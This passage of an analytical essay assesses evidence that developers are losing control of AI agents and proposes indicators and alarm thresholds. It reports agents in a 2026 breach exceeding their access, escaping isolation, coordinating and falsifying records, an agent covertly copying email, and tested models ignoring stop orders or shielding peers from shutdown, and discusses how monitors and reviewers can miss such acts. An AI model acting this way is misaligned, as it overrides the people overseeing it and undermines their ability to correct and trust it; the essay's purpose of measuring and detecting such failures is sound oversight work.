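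Of the year's incidents, the email case looks most like an agent pursuing a goal nobody gave it, because no known task called for secretly copying email. Training may well have caused this by accident, but that isn't reassuring in itself, because researchers expect unwanted goals to arise that way. It would be reassuring to learn that the agent had produced a meaningless fragment that never appeared again. Similar scripts written by agents in other sessions, particularly for the same recipient, would be much more worrying.

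### Loss of control or excessive persistence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. His main example was the Hugging Face breach. He said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

The other reading is that the agents were too persistent in carrying out their assigned tasks while some of the usual safeguards were off. OpenAI had said the models were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as Fortune (2026) reported in July, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Eurasia Review piece also blames excessive persistence and argues that it deserves as much attention as open hostility.

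These readings conflict less than they seem to. Russell says OpenAI asked its agents to do well in a hacking exam and they stole information to do so, and he largely agrees with the people who talk about persistence about the motive. He calls the breach loss of control because of what the agents did and what OpenAI failed to prevent, neither of which depends on the motive.

Russell's description is a little stronger than the published evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents compromised "parts of" its internal research infrastructure. METR confirmed that they gained administrator access to the software store, but its investigation didn't cover the later break-ins at OpenAI. Neither account describes the agents continuing after OpenAI ordered them to stop. The company didn't notice the suspicious activity until 19 July. It couldn't constrain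 the agents without knowing what they were doing, so it lacked control in practice while the activity went unnoticed, but nobody had yet tested whether it could regain control.

The argument about disabled safeguards is only partly right. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, as had AISI in its own test. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the actions OpenAI's agents took. But the barriers meant to keep those agents off the internet and away from one another were in place, and the agents got through them. Weak safeguards also can't explain why agents attempted things they knew to be out of bounds. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

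If persistence explains the agents' misbehaviour, that should probably reassure us more about their intentions than about our ability to control them. A persistent agent with no hostile aims will still try to get past whatever blocks its task, which can include its own restrictions. If developers keep rewarding agents for finishing hard tasks, this behaviour will become more dangerous as the agents become more capable. But it is easier to fix than a hidden goal. Testers can remove impossible tasks, state clearly which methods are forbidden, and check whether the agents then stay within bounds. If they don't, persistence becomes a less convincing explanation.

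### How strong each kind of event is as evidence

The table rates six kinds of event by how one case should change the official's 10% estimate that a developer's control over its agents is failing. The ratings are for a large developer that runs many agents for a year. They are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate any of the events differently.

| Event | How often it would occur if control were sound | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate, starting from 10% |
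|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in a staged test | Nearly every year, because researchers search for it | 1 to 1.5 | 10% to 14% |
| Unauthorised action for an assigned task | Often, when agents face hard or impossible tasks | 1.5 to 3 | 14% to 25% |
| Coordination among agents meant to be isolated | Sometimes, when they share any system that can carry messages | 2 to 6 | 18% to 40% |
| Concealment that survives correction | Rarely, though a faulty test could report it by mistake | 5 to 50 | 36% to 85% |
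| Pursuit of a goal nobody assigned | Rarely, once investigators have excluded a misread task or a malfunction | 8 to 60 | 47% to 87% |
| Activity that continues after a clear order to stop | Almost never, once the order has had time to reach every process | 20 to 200 | 69% to 96% |

The ranges for the last three overlap a good deal, so their order is uncertain. The gap between them and the first two is much more reliable, because staged misbehaviour and unauthorised actions have appeared in models from several developers.

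The rating for unauthorised action is much lower than the official would have given it before 2026. In her grid of explanations, she put the chance of seeing stolen credentials at 60% if something was wrong and 5% if control was sound, a ratio of 12. But in AISI's test, agents acted without authority in 8% of runs, and the institute could still stop them. At that rate, the chance of at least one case in 50 runs is about 99%. If she raises her 5% to 30%, the ratio falls to 2. A developer running millions of sessions will eventually see almost any such act, so the entry for unauthorised action should now specify a rate.

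The official can't completely avoid circular reasoning here. She lowers the rating because unauthorised actions seem common at developers that are still in control. If Russell is right, some of those developers had already lost control, and the same incidents should have raised the rating. Nobody has a set of cases in which everyone agrees whether control was sound. Her best option is to count cases like AISI's, where somebody tried to stop the agents and succeeded.

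Coordination gets a moderate rating because it has several innocent causes. The software store at OpenAI wasn't designed to keep users' activity separate, and some of the agents had learned to collaborate in training. Coordination may still justify strong action, whatever the agents' motives. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, so a developer that has only tested agents one at a time doesn't know what a thousand of them can do together.

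None of the 2026 incidents clearly shows concealment that survives correction. In the staged sabotage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro confessed when the project leader questioned it. At Hugging Face, the agents falsified records, but the investigation covered only a few days and didn't examine whether retraining would have stopped them. To find out, a developer would have to train against the behaviour and then look for it in new situations, preferably with a test not used in the training.

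The OpenAI email scripts and the ROME incident may both be cases of a goal nobody assigned. ROME is an agentic model that researchers working with Alibaba tested in 2025, and the Hindustan Times reports that they saw it try to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. Mining turns computing power into money, which would be useful for many goals, but the model could also have come across it by chance during training. The official shouldn't apply the full ratio of 8 to 60 to either case until somebody has ruled out the more ordinary explanations.

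The closest example of an AI continuing to act after an order to stop comes from a staged test. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 discovered that the company founder it was working for was misleading his investors. He told it to stop taking actions, but in one run it later warned the investors. This still counts as ignoring a stop order, even though many people would approve of the warning. The result belongs in the first row of the table because researchers built the test to produce failures.

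The Eurasia Review piece describes a hypothetical military logistics system that confirms a suspension while a second agent, to which it delegated some of the work, keeps redirecting shipments. An ordinary software fault could cause this, so it would be little evidence that the agent had goals of its own. It would still be strong evidence that control was failing, because the responsible person had tried to stop the operation and couldn't. For real systems, the entry should therefore set a deadline by which all activity must stop, and rely on records that the agent can't change.

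The official can also learn from agents that do stop. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that agents would carry on after a stop order if control were failing, and a 1% chance if it were sound. When they stop, as they did in AISI's test, her estimate of the chance that control is failing should fall from 10% to about 7%. This should reassure her only a little, and even less if she might have missed activity that continued. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do.

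The agents at Hugging Face acted without authority, coordinated and falsified records as part of one effort to fool a scorer, so the official shouldn't multiply the ratios from different rows. She should start from the strongest row that the case satisfies, which is coordination. The year's incidents also overlap, because several came from hacking tests in which developers or evaluators had told their agents to break into systems.

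After an incident, investigators can find out which row it belongs in. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to ask whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, whether separate copies worked together, and whether it would have gone further under different circumstances. They should also find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's proposed fix would deal with the cause. METR's own investigation of the breach didn't cover the last three of these questions. Until somebody answers them, the official should treat the breach as coordination and keep her estimate between 18% and 40%.

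## Measuring slow change

Every incident of 2026 had a date and a log, so investigators could examine afterwards whether an agent had lied or ignored an order. People could also lose control gradually, without a distinct incident to investigate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it. Small disruptions accumulate and weaken a system until something triggers a catastrophe.

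By then a warning is too late, so a list also needs quantities that somebody measures regularly. For an organisation that hands work to AI, these are how much of the work AI does, how much of that work people check, and whether people could still take it back. AI could do nearly all the work without people losing control, as long as they kept checking it and could take it back.

AI research is a good test case because AI companies have begun to publish figures on it, and because agents that do this research may be building the models and monitors that other people will rely on.

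### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype index using a scale from the research group Epoch AI. At AL0, the bottom of the scale, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no person involved.

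Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, which its own models rated. If those models count too much as leading, the index will be too high. Outsiders could check for this by rating a random sample themselves, which may become possible because Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. A newer model might also rate the same work differently. Anthropic could check for this by having one model rate the February and August records together.

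The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make a steady change look sudden. Suppose a typical task needed a person to step in five times in February and twice in August, and the rater counts Claude as leading when people step in no more than twice. Many tasks would then meet that standard at about the same time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of the year. That may be right, but the remaining tasks could be the hardest to hand over.

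A rise in the index should hardly change the official's estimate of how likely it is that control is failing, because any company with a useful system would give it more work. The index still belongs on the list, because a rise is a reason to check more. A flaw in supervision confined to work that Claude leads could have affected at most one task in 100 in February and about one in four in August.

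### How fast the research is going

Anthropic reported in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared to contradict this. After 11 weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

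The two claims use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's earlier pace. METR estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the work would be going 1.2 times as fast as before without that contribution, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7 (2.0/1.2). The full effect of AI is probably larger, because AI was already helping the researchers in the earlier period. METR also had data from newer, unreleased models, so both claims could have been right when they were made.

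METR estimated from benchmark scores that the acceleration was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

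Staff opinion is a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

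The pace of research is a measure of capability. It affects control indirectly, because faster research leaves people less time to adapt. If a company needs six months to build and test a new safeguard, and its models now improve twice as fast, the models will have advanced twice as far by the time the safeguard is ready.

METR's time horizon also measures capability. METR times hired programmers on a set of tasks, then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which its success rate falls to 50%.

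The best models have reached the limit of what the test can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as being at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and validate, and that values near the ceiling are especially noisy. If horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, a 16-hour horizon will reach between 52 and 128 hours within a year, but the current test could still show only "at least 16". A tripwire set at 40 hours might therefore never go off. Even with a better test, the official could learn from a 40-hour horizon that a model can do a week's work, but not whether anyone could stop it.

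### How much of the work people check

Human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The best evidence of what can happen next comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the firm and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

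The firm reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
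| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total was growing too. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 the firm had 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and 99 of those (32%) had no human review. The number of unreviewed pull requests thus grew about ninefold, and the typical pull request also became longer. Over the same period, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the total more than tripled, so reviewers were still falling behind.

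He and colleagues did not find that quality suffered. The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI review may have caught many of the mistakes that people used to catch, and a reviewer who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully. But tracking reversals and bug fixes misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one firm, which had chosen to invest heavily in AI, and developers decided for themselves when to start using it.

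For loss of control, the drop in human review matters more than the steady quality. If an agent hid a back door in working code, nobody would have a reason to reverse the change. An AI reviewer might catch the back door, but it might also share the agent's blind spots, or even protect the agent, as models did in the California shutdown experiment. So the firm's figures show that it had come to depend on its AI reviewers, but not whether those reviewers would catch deliberate sabotage.

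Findings from other projects are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers may be working harder on the code they read while leaving more code unread.

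A fall in human review can also be deliberate. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code. A review rate of zero there would not indicate that reviewers had stopped paying attention, but the company would need another check that it could show works. The list should record whether the rate fell because someone decided to lower it or because reviewers couldn't keep up.

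According to Anthropic's September figures, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, according to Mint. This is an improvement on the after-the-fact monitoring that Carlucci and colleagues found in the companies' public documents. The monitor analysed over a billion decisions during the month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A separate system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

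A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything forbidden, or that the monitor missed most of what they tried. Anthropic could tell the difference by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor stopped. If it stopped only half of them, agents would probably be attempting forbidden actions at about twice the published rate. The company would have to repeat the test with each new model, particularly if the model's reasoning became harder to read.

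The figure of 50 cases a week matters just as much. If the number of agents doubled and people still reviewed 50 cases, the share of agent activity they reviewed would halve, even though the weekly report would look the same.

### Whether people could still reverse it

Checking is of little use if the person who finds a problem can't undo it. Companies already record when code changes are reversed, but most reversals undo a single change that somebody noticed. Reversing six months of agents' work is harder, because later code depends on earlier code and the people who understood it may have moved on. Research cited by He and colleagues suggests that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of the code they own.

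A company could use drills to measure how well its staff can work without AI agents. It could pick a service at random, ask the staff to restore last month's version without help from agents, and record how long they took. If the restoration took a day in January and a week in June, control would have weakened even if no agent had misbehaved. How much this matters depends on how quickly a fault in that service could cause serious harm. The company could also withdraw the agents from one team for a week and note which work stopped.

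| Measure | What it bears on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | How much depends on the checks | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Pace of model improvement | Capability, and the time people have to adapt | The result varies with the benchmarks and the baseline |
| METR's time horizon | Capability only | The test can't measure the best models |
| Share of code changes with a human comment | Control | Comments can be trivial, and silent reviewers can be careful |
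| Share of agent decisions blocked | Control, once someone knows how much the monitor misses | A low rate can be good or bad news |
| Time to restore a service without agents | Control | Drills cost working time and can be staged to go well |

Anthropic also reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. This figure measures effort and belongs in neither column, because a company could put more effort into safety while becoming less able to stop its agents.

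### Gradual disempowerment

The same problem could arise across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through small steps, without any AI system setting out to take power.

The argument starts from the fact that firms have needed workers and customers, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had reason to take people's interests into account. If AI can do the work more cheaply, an institution can function without people's cooperation and has less reason to serve them. People would still have formal powers such as voting, but those could weaken too. For example, firms that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, which could make it harder for workers to recover their position. Kulveit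 and colleagues argue that existing trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden advance in AI capabilities.

On this argument, two figures worth tracking are the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing them. For government decisions about individuals, such as benefit claims, a statistical office could record how many an official had actually examined and how often an appeal to a person changed the result. Most of these figures are ambiguous. The wage share could fall because of rising rents or ordinary machinery, and a fall need not mean that people lose political influence, since pensioners keep a good deal of it without working. The share of appeals that succeed is a more direct measure of control, because it shows whether a person can still overturn the system's decisions.

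Measurement alone would not prevent the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society as well as more research and data. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one route, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can't afford basic necessities. There is no single dangerous model to fix on that route, so much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and securing people's livelihoods.

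The main objection to the gradual disempowerment account is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar account, points out that both assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a strong assumption, because workers who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and go to court for years afterwards, and widespread unrest could interrupt the progress that is displacing them. Anyone who expects gradual disempowerment therefore has to explain why resistance would fail at each stage.

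The best reply is that each step benefits whoever takes it. A firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that automates, and people get used to slow change. The software firm is a small example of this, where human review declined while output doubled and nobody had an obvious reason to complain. But people will defend their livelihoods much harder than they defend code review, so the example only weakly answers the objection.

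Attempts to reverse a step would be better evidence for either side. Suppose a city tries to return benefits decisions to human caseworkers after complaints about an AI system. If it succeeds within a few months at a reasonable cost, resistance still works. If many cities try and give up because they no longer have the staff or the records, the argument for gradual disempowerment becomes much stronger.

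### Statistical signals before a tipping point

Some systems change slowly for years and then very fast. A lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms with little visible effect until algae suddenly take over. As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and look for it as a warning sign.

A simple model shows how this would appear in data. Let *x* be the distance from normal, and let *a* be the fraction of today's distance that remains tomorrow:

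> *x* tomorrow = *a* × *x* today + a new random disturbance

Half of a disturbance is gone after one day if *a* is 0.5, but only after more than six days if *a* is 0.9. As *a* rises, each day's value also becomes more like the previous day's, and the swings get larger. If the disturbances have variance *s*², the variance of *x* settles at *s*²/(1 − *a*²), which is 1.3*s*² when *a* is 0.5 and 5.3*s*² when *a* is 0.9. An analyst can therefore look for rising variance and a rising correlation between one day and the next, even if she can't observe the recovery directly.

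Something similar could happen to a review team. Suppose the team can review 100 code changes a day and receives 80. If a new model produces a burst of 100 extra changes, the team clears the backlog in five days. If it normally receives 95 a day, clearing the same burst takes 20 days. The longer recovery would show that the team had little spare capacity, and would do so before the backlog became permanent.

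Recovery times fail as a signal if reviewers respond to pressure by approving changes without reading them, because the backlog still clears on time. They are therefore useful only alongside a measure of how carefully people review. Using them also requires a long record under fairly constant conditions, which is hard to get at a company that changes its models every few months.

Some of the evidence for such signals also contains a selection error, which the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings described in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). Researchers often test the signals on historical cases chosen because the system collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they looked only at the systems that had collapsed, the standard statistics gave too many false alarms.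 Chance events can push a system in one direction for a while, which can look like slow recovery.

The mistake is to treat the probability of the signal given a collapse as if it were the probability of a collapse given the signal. Suppose somebody studies companies that lost control of their agents and finds that review backlogs had been growing at 90% of them. If backlogs had also been growing at 60% of companies that kept control, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. Boettiger and Hastings point out that repeated experiments avoid the problem, because the researcher also sees the cases where nothing collapsed.

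In October 2026, Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* described a paper in the journal *Patterns*, by physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, that appeared to offer a more precise method. They say that a formula can predict when certain chatbots will switch from helpful answers to harmful ones.

An early version of *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) describes a different kind of tipping point, which a language model can reach as it writes. The paper analyses a single attention head, the component that determines how much weight each earlier word gets when the model chooses the next one. The model's own words join the text that it draws on, and the balance of that text can tip towards harmful content. In the paper's simplified version of a language model, every later output is then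 harmful too. The paper's formula predicts how many outputs the model will produce before this happens.

*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) tested a closely related formula on six models, using 18 combinations of model and prompt. In two combinations, the formula's geometry classed harmless sentences as harmful. Both involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which negates a false claim but shares most of its words. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) reports good agreement between a related theory and models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are small, and the results don't show that the method would work on the largest agents.

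A developer might use such a formula to interrupt a conversation before it turned harmful. But it predicts a change in what a chatbot writes within a conversation, often within a single answer. It doesn't measure whether reviewers are falling behind over months, or whether an agent would stop when told to. Despite the headline, the official has no reason to add it to a list of indicators for loss of control.

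## Setting thresholds and making sure a crossing is seen

At the software firm, the share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Whether that drop should have set off an alarm depends on the threshold, which should be chosen before the share falls. Choosing it means weighing the risk of a false alarm, in which people respond although control is sound, against the risk of a miss, in which they do nothing although control is failing.

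### The cost of each mistake

Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, *L* the loss from a miss, and *p* the probability that control is failing. If the official responds, she risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. If she does nothing, she risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × *L*. She should respond when the second is larger, which rearranges to:

> respond when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

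The simpler threshold of *C*/*L* for taking a precaution follows the same logic, but *L* there was the whole loss that the precaution would avert, and here it is the loss from a miss minus the burden of responding.

Suppose an alarm monitors the network traffic of a developer's agents. In any month there is a 1% chance that control is failing. The alarm goes off in 90% of months when control is failing and 10% of months when it isn't. In 1,000 months, control would be failing in 10, and the alarm would go off in nine of them. It would also go off in 99 of the other 990. So when the alarm goes off, there is a 9 in 108 chance, or 8.3%, that control is failing.

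If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the official should respond whenever the probability that an alarm is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Although 11 out of 12 alarms will be false, each has about an 8% chance of being real, so the official should respond to every one.

| Policy over 1,000 months | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 10 | 500*C* |
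| Always respond | 990 | 0 | 990*C* |
| Respond to every alarm | 99 | 1 | 149*C* |

If failures were rarer, with a base rate of 0.1%, the same alarm would raise the probability only to 0.9%, which is below the 2% threshold for suspending the agents. But she could still have a person read the logs. If the burden of doing so is a hundredth that of suspending the agents, the threshold for reading them is about 0.02%. She can then have the logs read after every alarm and suspend the agents only if the findings raise the probability above 2%. This works as long as reading the logs takes less time than the agents need to do serious harm.

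The rule helps much less when *L* is enormous. If a miss could mean human extinction, the threshold is so close to zero that almost any alarm would justify almost any response, and the decision depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. When losses are bounded, people can at least argue about whether a miss would be 50 or 500 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Whether people stop listening

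The calculation assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and meteorologists have long worried that this makes people less likely to respond to later ones.

Simmons and Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. This would fit with people having learned to ignore the warnings, but casualty figures don't show how anyone responded to them. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents' guesses at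 the ratio were also unrelated to the actual one.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, with advice from a system that sometimes raised false alarms. Giving them a probability along with the forecast significantly improved their decisions, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not.

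The official's alarm would still be worth having even if staff paid it much less attention. If they responded to only 70% of alarms, the total cost in the example would rise from 149*C* to about 254*C*, which is still half the cost of never responding. The road-salt experiment also suggests an easy way to improve the alarm, which is to state the probability each time it is sent ("about one in 12 of these is real").

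Alarms about AI agents may wear people out faster than tornado warnings do. The same few employees would get them, perhaps daily, and their employer would lose money each time they stopped the agents. Whoever runs the alarm should therefore record how often and how quickly staff respond.

### Limit evaluations and safety margins

Somebody has to turn a capability threshold such as "can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon" into a test. Most existing tests are much easier than the real task. A model that can't answer exam questions about pathogens is clearly far from being able to guide anyone, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. Once models pass the easy tests, the results no longer show whether the models are dangerous.

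Karnofsky proposes to fix this by describing the hardest test first. In his limit evaluation for weapons, people with no deep expertise would attempt laboratory work as difficult as making a weapon, using a harmless substitute such as a pathogen that can't spread between people. Some would have the model's help and others only search engines and textbooks. The result would depend on how often the group with the model succeeded and by how much it beat the other group. A precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

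A test like this is slow and expensive, so its main use is to show what cheaper tests should measure. If a team can argue that passing the limit evaluation requires a certain skill, it can test for that skill alone. A model that lacks the skill is probably below the threshold.

A model that passes the limit evaluation might still be harmless outside the laboratory, but no harder test would be available to find out. Karnofsky therefore argues that the developer should assume the model may well have the capability, and act accordingly. Without such a rule, a developer could respond to every bad result by asking for another test.

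His entry on AI research shows how much still depends on wording. One way to cross its threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress compared with 2022–2024. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but its baseline starts in March 2024, so the estimate can't be used to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Somebody has to define both the size of the acceleration and the comparison period before the measurement comes in.

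A limit evaluation for control itself would test the people and procedures as well as the model. The Eurasia Review piece suggests one for defence programmes. Under stress, operators would have to revoke an AI system's authority across every process it had delegated work to, confirm from independent records that everything had stopped, and keep essential functions going without it. Passing this test would be reassuring, and an organisation that failed would learn that it would struggle in an emergency.

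A threshold also has to be below the level people think is dangerous, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. Suppose the official thinks that agents become too dangerous for current safeguards once they can complete 40-hour tasks. The developer tests every three months and needs six months to build new safeguards, so the warning has to come nine months before models reach that level. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of 4.8 in that time, and the threshold should be about 8 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the threshold should be about 16 hours. The best models have already reached both figures, so a developer that accepted these assumptions would already be late to start building the new safeguards.

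A larger margin means more false alarms, and a developer that has to deal with them has a reason to argue for a smaller margin. The developer can also reduce the margin it needs by testing monthly or building the safeguards early.

### IST's warning levels

Thresholds are harder to write for incidents than for test scores, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scale for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) shows. They based it on systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. In February they took no formal position on which level the world had reached. In IST's *Q&A*, Ritika Verma said the scale's levels should help policymakers see when to "pause, take stock, and stage a calibrated intervention". The table summarizes the criteria and compares them with the events of 2026.

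| Level | Criteria | Does 2026 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use | No |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | No, because some cases came from ordinary use |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator | Yes |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators together; more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated behaviour | Probably |
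| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or autonomous operation that actively undermines safety mechanisms | On some readings |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system successfully pursuing misaligned objectives, with cascading effects across connected systems | Hardly, though the wording leaves room for argument |

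The Hugging Face breach involved at least three of IST's indicators. The agents obtained unauthorized access, falsified records, and coordinated in ways that got around human control, which IST counts as manipulation. The breach also caused measurable harm, since Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express. The breach reached level 4 if meeting any one criterion is enough, but not if an event must meet everything before the "and/or", because incidents in real use were not widespread.

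The scale's wording would even allow someone who wanted to raise the alarm to argue for level 5, because the UN panel judged the agents' goal to be misaligned and the damage spread from OpenAI's test to another company. It would also allow someone who wanted to play down the incident to argue for level 1, because the agents were in an evaluation.

Level 4 is probably the most natural reading, but it is less dramatic than it sounds. The coding agent that wiped a database in 2025 did measurable harm, and IST gave the case three labels. On this reading, that one minor, reversible accident had already put the world at level 4 before IST published the scale.

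The criteria need rates and time limits to work as thresholds. For example, "widespread" could become "at three or more developers within six months". The scale would also need a rule for lowering the level after a quiet year and a named body to decide the level, since two careful readers can currently disagree by four steps.

### Combining tests into one score

A single number would avoid arguments about wording. In November, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposed one. It draws on theories of crime in which harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision. For AI systems, the paper measures misaligned motive (*M*), harm-enabling capability (*C*) and monitoring evasion (*E*).

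They divide these three factors into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking, hacking ability and sabotage, and measure them with 29 tasks. Each aspect gets a score from 0 to 1. They average the aspects within each factor and multiply the results:

> loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

The three scores are multiplied, so a model that cannot evade monitoring gets zero, however capable it is and whatever its goals. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.096. If its monitoring evasion score rose from 0.4 to 0.6, it would get 0.144.

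To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios with 20 versions each and ran them on 13 models. A run counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and a separate model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when it checked the record. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. When they compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounts for only about a third of that variation. With only 13 models, the true correlation across models could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95.

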